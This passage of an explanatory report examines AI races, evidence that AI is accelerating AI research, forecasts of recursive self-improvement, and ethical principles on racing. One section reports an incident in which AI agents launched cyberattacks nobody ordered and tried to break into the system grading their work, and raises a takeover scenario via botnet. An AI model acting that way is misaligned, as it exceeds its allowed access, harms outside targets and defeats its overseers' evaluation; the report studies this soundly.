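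Rivalry makes it harder to pause recursive self-improvement. If AI has made a laboratory's research four times as fast, a six-week pause loses it what would once have been 24 weeks of progress. The leader has the most to lose from stopping just when outsiders most want it to stop, and it may not believe that its rivals would stop too.

This reasoning has two weak points. Self-improvement adds little to the value of winning if research doesn't accelerate or if spies quickly copy the results. A larger lead can also make a developer feel secure enough to slow down, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race. Racing and self-improvement are most dangerous together when rivals are close and each thinks self-improvement is about to speed up.

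Misuse is part of two of the three risks that Rendall and colleagues name for a race to superintelligence, though they don't list it separately. The first is being overtaken, since at most one side can win and it may not be the United States. Losing is dangerous mainly if the winner would use its AI against the loser. The second is war, which a race would make more likely partly by increasing tension over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. War gives both sides a reason to use AI as a weapon.

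The third risk is losing control of AI. According to Rendall and colleagues, a race would both reduce safety work and make it harder for the United States and China to do that work together.

### An attack that nobody ordered

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 was closer to a loss of control, though people often discuss it alongside misuse. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models for download. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to break into the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

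This wasn't misuse, because no person intended the attacks, so a filter for malicious customers would have found none. The remedies are closer supervision of agents, limits on what they can access, and better alignment. The incident is still relevant to the first premise, since a criminal could order equally capable agents to do similar things on purpose. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage would be similar whether a criminal or the agents themselves had started it.

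### Does faster AI also protect people?

AI can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist attacks by quantum computers.

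This case strongly supports the first premise. In a joint statement three days earlier, the NSA (which makes and breaks codes for the US government) and two other US agencies linked the discoveries to the models' general ability to solve hard mathematics problems. Developers cannot easily train a model to excel at mathematics but be useless at codebreaking. Experts cited in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to switch to the new standards quickly.

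The disclosure is also a good example of cooperation between rivals. The two companies restricted access to their findings and agreed not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Racing had not made either of them careless in this case. But neither had to delay a product or slow its research, and an insecure internet would hurt both, so the agreement doesn't show that they would accept a limit that let one of them fall behind.

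Anthropic and OpenAI argue that this kind of testing gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is convincing here because the weaknesses had always existed and a replacement was ready. Two companies also found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third laboratory, perhaps in another country, could probably find them too.

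Known weaknesses can still take years to fix, however. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the two companies plan to switch their own systems to new encryption by the middle of 2027, but US and British authorities have set a goal of the start of 2031 for the wider change. An organisation that kept to the official date would use the old encryption for three and a half years longer than the companies. Some of the damage may already be impossible to prevent, because ABC News also reports that adversaries of the United States are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, and new encryption can't protect data they have already copied. Researchers also expect attacks to improve, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

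How much AI helps defenders depends on the threat. A browser maker can send a fix to a billion people in days, which favours defenders. Biological attacks favour the attacker, because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. AI offers the least protection against a government or company that seizes power, because that government or company would have better AI than the people it threatens.

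Defensive AI also depends on its owners wanting it. After the Minab strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That could save lives if commanders allow time for the checks. But Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

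For most kinds of misuse, getting a new ability before attackers do helps defenders more than getting it soon. If both receive the same model on the same day, faster progress only means that the next dangerous ability arrives before people have dealt with the last one. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about two months. To give them longer, a developer would have to keep a finished product off the market while its rivals caught up.

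## How near the risks are

There is now good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Specialists disagree about how near three other events are, partly because AI companies keep much of the relevant data secret. Faster research may start to produce AI that speeds up research further. People may stop being involved in AI research altogether. Someone may also become able to cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, which could happen while people are still involved in the research.

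### An inspection of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the AI testing nonprofit METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. With the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

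METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many standard tests into one number. It compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025, including models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
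|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

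METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this estimate very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

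The inspection took place shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so the company had a reason to make its research look fast. But METR took no payment, and it found that Anthropic had understated the speedup in public. In an August document, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its own policy requires further action. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a private version of that document that it was plausible the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

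### Another explanation for the speed-up

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled once before, when AI agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

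The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Each company sped up once, whereas one might expect the industry's pace to have doubled twice if reasoning models caused the first jump and AI assistance the second. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later.

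This would also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the late 2025 acceleration. The disagreement is about why the fast pace has continued, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

The data are consistent with a mixture of causes. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that it fits one large jump, when Anthropic moved to its bigger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, which is still a considerable speedup. AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much of the doubling it caused.

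### What the companies' own figures measure

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures also suggest that AI is helping, but they count code without accounting for its importance. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the company's new code, but some lines matter far more than others. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that nearly all its engineers used Codex, its coding agent, and that they were merging 70% more code changes a week. That figure is also more than a year old.

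Anthropic has also reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. This could mean that coding has become enormously faster but the extra code is worth little, so researchers now spend their time on other bottlenecks. Or coding may have become moderately faster and the extra code may be very valuable. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated in July 2026 that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

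The claim that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development is more relevant to self-improvement. But that 26% may be the easiest part of the work, in which case it would be little help in predicting how soon Claude could lead the hardest part.

Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised a survey in which employees judged how much the company's model could do. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that model was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

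People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, and the experiment has become hard to repeat. By early 2026, 30% to 50% of the programmers in a follow-up said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the follow-up probably understated the benefit.

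After Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that a third party do the surveys and interviews. METR's inspection partly met this suggestion.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own computer code.

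Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a sharp break in the trend in pretraining loss in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has since fallen about seven times as fast, at a rate of about 0.156 a year.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep these numbers private. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that they show competitors where the company stands. The data are therefore unlikely to be mere advertising, but there are several reasons not to conclude that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast as before.

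One problem with using loss to measure capability is that it does not reflect what a model learns after pre-training. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains.

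The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its old trend, but two indices of its models' capabilities have shown no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that some models gain more than others from producing longer answers.

AI assistance may not be the main cause of the recent faster fall in loss either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described the model that appeared around the time of the break in similar terms. If this is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. If it keeps falling at the new rate through 2027,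 a backlog of human research will no longer be a good explanation.

### Does the speed-up compound?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the inspection, thinks the doubling at Anthropic implies a much larger change in how fast its researchers work. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has three steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Computing power didn't speed up, so methods must have done all of the extra work. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
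2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in a standard economic model, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

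Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with the estimate but has the usual weaknesses of self-reports. The estimate also depends heavily on the speed-up it starts from. If Anthropic's true speed-up is 1.4, the figure METR gets when it includes every developer, the same arithmetic in the first two steps gives about three times as much labour instead of nine.

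Cotra is more worried that the gains will compound. Suppose that every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed of research again. Starting from today's doubled pace, the next two years' worth would take 12 months, the following two would take six, and the two after that would take three. Anthropic would make six years' worth of progress in 21 months, compared with three and a half years' worth if the pace stayed doubled. In Cotra's simple extrapolation, superintelligence arrives within a year.

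METR's inspection gives some support to this worry. Its researchers found no bottleneck in computing power or data holding Anthropic back, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But the details are redacted.

Tom Davidson of Forethought updated less. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that research will then keep accelerating. He considers the evidence for the first strong. On the second, he breaks the loop into three links:

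- **Better models provide more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in capability brought a big rise in useful labour.
- **More labour produces more research.** Anthropic's pace could not have doubled if a shortage of computing power had already cancelled out the extra labour. This counts against the most pessimistic economists, but the shortage could still bite later.
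- **More research produces better models.** Davidson thinks this link is only slightly stronger than he had believed.

Davidson concludes that compounding "still could go either way". This is the more reasonable reading of the public evidence, because one doubling shows that the pace can rise, but a forecast of compounding needs evidence that each rise causes the next. He adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without compounding, and he doesn't think society could handle that.

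### Tests on research work

Most benchmark tasks have a clear right answer. Long projects often don't, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, because the goal may change along the way and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Two tests from 2026 were designed to resemble such work more closely.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important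 findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness for recursive self-improvement, where models have to judge their own progress.

A study from the summer of 2026 tested whether AI agents could do AI research. The experimenters took questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results without seeing the papers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that the agents could do the engineering but "failed spectacularly" at the rest. They did not respond to feedback or start again when an approach had clearly failed.

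These results limit what METR's figure can mean. If AI were already a good independent researcher, it should have done better on questions that researchers had chosen for themselves. But the tests don't contradict METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. An assistant that needs direction can still save a great deal of time. The summer study also predates the newest models, and developers are trying hard to fix the weaknesses it found.

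### When people could leave the loop

The shortest forecasts assume that recent trends will continue. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended Anthropic's own figures and projected that Claude would be leading most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). According to Salvaggio, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November that AI was "a couple of months away" from matching the best people at AI research. Anthropic's researchers were less specific, telling METR of "signs of life" that suggested important autonomous contributions could come soon.

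In his October 2025 essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI was improving parts of its successors, with growing autonomy, but was not yet improving itself. METR's findings a year later fit that description well.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast a different milestone, "Minimal AGI", which is a system that can do the cognitive tasks typical people can do. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Typical people can't build frontier models, so Minimal AGI could arrive well before AI research runs without people. It could also arrive later, since AI might become excellent at research while remaining poor at some ordinary tasks.

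Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine worked in universities and five worked elsewhere. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

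Most company researchers saw a clear path to automation through steady improvements. The academics were more likely to see major obstacles, especially in choosing research ideas. To explain the difference, company researchers said they had watched progress at first hand and seen past objections fail, while academics said the companies attract believers and have to impress investors. One participant said that many people in China regard an intelligence explosion as impossible or years away.

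The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 (14%) took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts. People who dismiss the subject were less likely to be found or to agree to an interview. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

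### The sceptics

Sceptics disagree with short timelines for several reasons. Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on technology and culture, accepts that models have improved at code and mathematics. He attributes much of this improvement to training that rewards answers a program can check, and he doubts that it will extend to choosing problems or recognising a dead end. He also thinks that copies of one model working together would converge on the same ideas, which he compares to placing a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

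Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more fundamental objection. He argues that models trained mainly to predict text lack a real understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that more training of the same kind won't give them these abilities. If he is right, AI might automate much of today's research and still stop making progress, because that research improves the wrong kind of system.

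In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing new methods from building useful products and from people adopting them. They expect the last two to take decades where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, a model that passes the bar exam still can't do a lawyer's job. Their argument is strong against forecasts of sudden economic change, but weaker against a self-improvement loop inside an AI company, because the company can use its own model the day it is finished, without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to approve it.

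In *When AI Builds AI*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET proposes watching three kinds of indicator: broad capability, benchmarks specific to AI research, and signs of automation inside companies. Participants in Field and colleagues' study also named results that would change their minds. One wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive, and Cotra now estimates that it does so at Anthropic.

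| Point of disagreement | What should persuade sceptics | What should persuade people with short timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Do gains on benchmarks carry over to open-ended research? | Agents repeat the NeurIPS test and the papers' authors accept most of their work | Benchmark scores keep rising but the authors still reject the work |
| Is AI causing a speed-up that compounds? | Anthropic's pace rises well above twice the old rate | The pace stays at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024 |
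| Will computing power hold research back? | Progress keeps accelerating at a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing | Extra AI labour brings smaller and smaller gains |
| Will automated research quickly change the wider world? | Businesses and hospitals hand over whole jobs within months | Laboratories race ahead while other employers adopt AI slowly |

Outsiders could settle the first point soon, because anyone can test a public model on unpublished questions. To settle the second and third, they would need data that companies can now choose not to release.

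### How earlier forecasts turned out

The oldest forecast was much too early. Good wrote in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Some recent predictions have also been too early. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic said that AI was writing more than 80% of the company's own code, and probably few other employers were further ahead.

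Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research have more often been too low than too high. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's main estimate is 1.9, and even the bottom of its 95% interval is well above Greenblatt's range. Todd also underestimated the effect in the spring of 2026, when he wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers more productive but probably not by enough for a large acceleration.

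METR's own people also made cautious forecasts. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggested that, on recent trends, AI might match people at difficult, months-long research projects "in under a decade". In February 2026 Kwa used a simple model to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032. Either date could still be right, but both now look late to people who extrapolate from METR's inspection.

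*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, has held up better than most. In it, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and three times as fast by early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks reality is several months ahead of the scenario, although METR's figure measures overall progress and the scenario's figures cover only algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo had lost some confidence in the scenario by late 2025, when his own estimate was around 2030. His change of mind is a reason not to rely on the most recent trend.

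Sceptics have also made predictions that failed. In 2022 LeCun said even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering that question correctly within about a year. Legg has been unusually steady, giving roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since at least 2011, and his forecast has not yet failed.

The record doesn't justify precise dates from anyone, but it gives some reason to take short forecasts more seriously than a year ago. When the speed of research has surprised people recently, it has been faster than expected more often than slower.

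### When catastrophic misuse becomes feasible

Catastrophic misuse can happen without recursive self-improvement, because a person can do the planning that the AI cannot. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 18 of the 25 researchers said automated AI research would worsen other risks from AI. One said it "just speeds up other threat models".

Hacking is the nearest danger, but specialists disagree about how fast it is growing. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. *How good is Mythos?*, which covers a wider range of hacking tests, finds it on trend or a few weeks ahead, and essentially tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If several companies reach the same ability at about the same time, one company's restraint delays the danger only slightly.

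Test scores in biology can be misleading. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on a set of practical questions about laboratory virology, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own areas. These scores don't show that a novice with a chatbot could do an expert's work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a summer 2025 trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Half could use AI and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

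So in mid-2025 a model could beat experts on written tests and still give a beginner little measurable help in the lab. This makes a biological catastrophe caused by a lone novice look less imminent than the test scores suggested. The result is less reassuring about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, so the trial can't show how much the best models of December 2026 would help a novice.

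## What ethical principles and declarations say

Researchers wrote ethical principles on AI races and self-improving AI years before anyone could measure how much AI speeds up AI research. A few of these principles cover both, but most AI guidelines focus on fairness, privacy and transparency.

### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017, AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the coast of California. The Future of Life Institute organised the meeting and kept only the proposals that at least 90% of those present supported. That left 23 principles, and the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) includes four that bear on racing or self-improvement:

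- **Principle 5, race avoidance:** Teams that develop AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".
- **Principle 18, AI arms race:** "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."
- **Principle 22, recursive self-improvement:** There must be "strict safety and control measures" for any AI "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity.
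- **Principle 23, common good:** Superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization".

Principle 5 is about the race to the bottom on safety. It sets no limit on the speed of development, so a company could follow it and still release models as fast as it liked, provided it kept to the agreed standards. It also has no provision for a team that refuses to cooperate, so a leading team that doubts its rivals' promises still has a reason to cut its own precautions.

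Despite its broader title, Principle 18 covers only lethal autonomous weapons, as Conn (2017) points out in a footnote to *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* It would not cover a contest between states to build superintelligence, or software such as Maven, which recommends targets but leaves the decision to a person.

Principle 23 applies more directly to the contest for superintelligence, because a state seeking a decisive advantage over its rivals would violate it. But any competitor can claim to be building superintelligence for everyone's benefit, and the principle provides no way to check that claim.

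The weak point of Principle 22 is the word "designed". Anthropic designed Claude as a general assistant and then used it to do AI research, so on a literal reading the principle might not apply to Claude. The principle also doesn't define "strict", specify who judges the measures, or require them to be ready before the system runs.

### Signatures and endorsements

By 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed the principles, according to the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023). The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Elon Musk. Signing evidently didn't require anyone to stay out of the race, since several signatories later led companies in it.

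California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in August 2018 through *ACR 215* (2018), a resolution with 73 sponsors. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, said it would help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). A competitive edge is a surprising benefit to expect from principles about avoiding races, though a state can compete without cutting safety.

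Legislators tried to renew the endorsement in 2023. The Assembly passed the new resolution 74 to 0, but it went no further than a Senate committee. A staff analysis for the Assembly, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), had noted that the principles were not legally binding and that the resolution did not specifically address the threat of human extinction, which AI company heads had warned about that May. Yet Principle 21, which the analysis reprints, covers "catastrophic or existential risks".

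### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018, when OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory, it published a Charter with an unusually specific promise about racing. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate ...". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

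OpenAI's Charter promised that the company would leave the race if a value-aligned rival got ahead. OpenAI could avoid this commitment, since it would decide which projects were value-aligned. The Charter also said that the company had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have influence, which committed it to staying near the front of the race. The Charter has no clause on self-improvement.

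The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had by then adopted a different list of principles. Altman (2026) set out these five principles in *Our principles* in April, and OpenAI described them as the guide to its work in its June public policy agenda. Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the new list has no promise to step aside. Altman instead expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

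This is weaker in that it has no trigger. But it is arguably more realistic, because several developers would hold back together, whereas the Charter required one company to give up its business to help another. OpenAI has never said that it withdrew the Charter's promise, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that promise still applies.

OpenAI's description of competition has changed too. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman write that commercial competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

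### Texts from Beijing, IEEE and UNESCO

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published 15 principles with several universities and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent (Xinhua, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, 2019). The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* call for global cooperation on governance "so as to avoid malicious AI race". The drafters didn't explain which races are malicious. They encouraged research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence but included no rule on self-improvement.

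These principles are some evidence that Chinese institutions care about more than winning, but China's government kept its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In both Beijing and California, people endorsed principles against racing while their governments tried to get ahead.

IEEE, the international engineers' association, included a chapter on advanced AI in drafts of its guide *Ethically Aligned Design* but not in the first full edition. The first draft, from 2016, had a seven-page chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence and a 12-page chapter on autonomous weapons. The second draft kept the superintelligence chapter, which discussed systems that act with more autonomy in more areas, according to an outline from Explore AI Ethics (2017). The first full edition, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), has no chapter on superintelligence or autonomous weapons, though it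 has chapters on well-being, personal data and AI that responds to emotions. Its general principles do include awareness of misuse.

In November 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time. None of the recommendation's ten principles deals with racing or self-improvement. The closest passage is a remark in the preamble that the "rapid development of AI technologies challenges their ethical implementation and governance". UNESCO (2021) limited the text to issues within its own mandate, which partly explains the omission.

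The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both the United States and China signed, covers deliberate misuse and loss of control, but not a race between developers or AI that improves itself. Governments may find it harder to agree on faults in their own conduct than on the harms AI could cause.

### How often guidelines mention either concern

Several reviews have counted the topics in AI guidelines. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) covers 84 documents, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) covers 36 prominent ones, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) covers 22. The largest review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023), sorts 200 documents under 17 principles.

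| Review | Documents | Fairness | Privacy | Transparency | Racing | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 81% | 56% | 87% | No separate count | No separate count |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 100% | 97% | 94% | No separate count | No separate count |
| Hagendorff | 22 | About 80% | About 80% | About 70% | About a third, counted with military and dual use | No separate count |
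| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 75.5% | 68.5% | 82.5% | No separate count | No separate count |

Hagendorff's figure of about a third is the only estimate of the share of guidelines that mention racing, and it is probably too high for guidelines in general. It includes guidelines that mention only military uses of AI or "dual use" (technology with both civilian and military applications). His sample was also small and contained the Asilomar Principles, the OpenAI Charter, the Beijing Principles and two versions of IEEE's guide, which are among the texts most likely to mention an arms race or advanced AI.

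The other reviews put racing under broader headings. Jobin and colleagues found some warnings about an arms race but counted them under avoiding harm, with calls for safety and security. The nearest heading in Corrêa and colleagues' review combines cooperation, fair competition and open source. A guideline calling for more competition could fall under that heading, although more competition might make a race worse.

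No review reports how many guidelines mention self-improvement. Some guidelines may still do so, since a reviewer could file Principle 22 under safety. But Hagendorff made separate headings even for topics that only a few guidelines covered, such as protecting whistleblowers, so he would probably have made one for self-improvement if it had been at all common.

Academic writing has changed more recently. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) reviewed 179 documents, most of them research papers. Safety, which included catastrophic risks from AI more capable than people, was the second most discussed of 19 topics, after fairness. This is weak evidence of what governments and companies put in their guidelines, since the review mainly covers what researchers discuss. The four earlier reviews mostly cover texts written before ChatGPT, so they are also a poor guide to the guidelines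 of 2026.

### Calls for a pause or a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that described AI laboratories as in an "out-of-control race". It asked every laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 31,810 people signed it, by the institute's count. The pause was to include all the key developers and be verifiable by outsiders. Including all of them fits the models of racing, in which a company that stops alone mostly loses ground. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

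The letter made no specific demand about self-improvement, but Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 did. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build a new system at least as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers recursive self-improvement better than Principle 22 because it applies even to systems that nobody designed to improve themselves.

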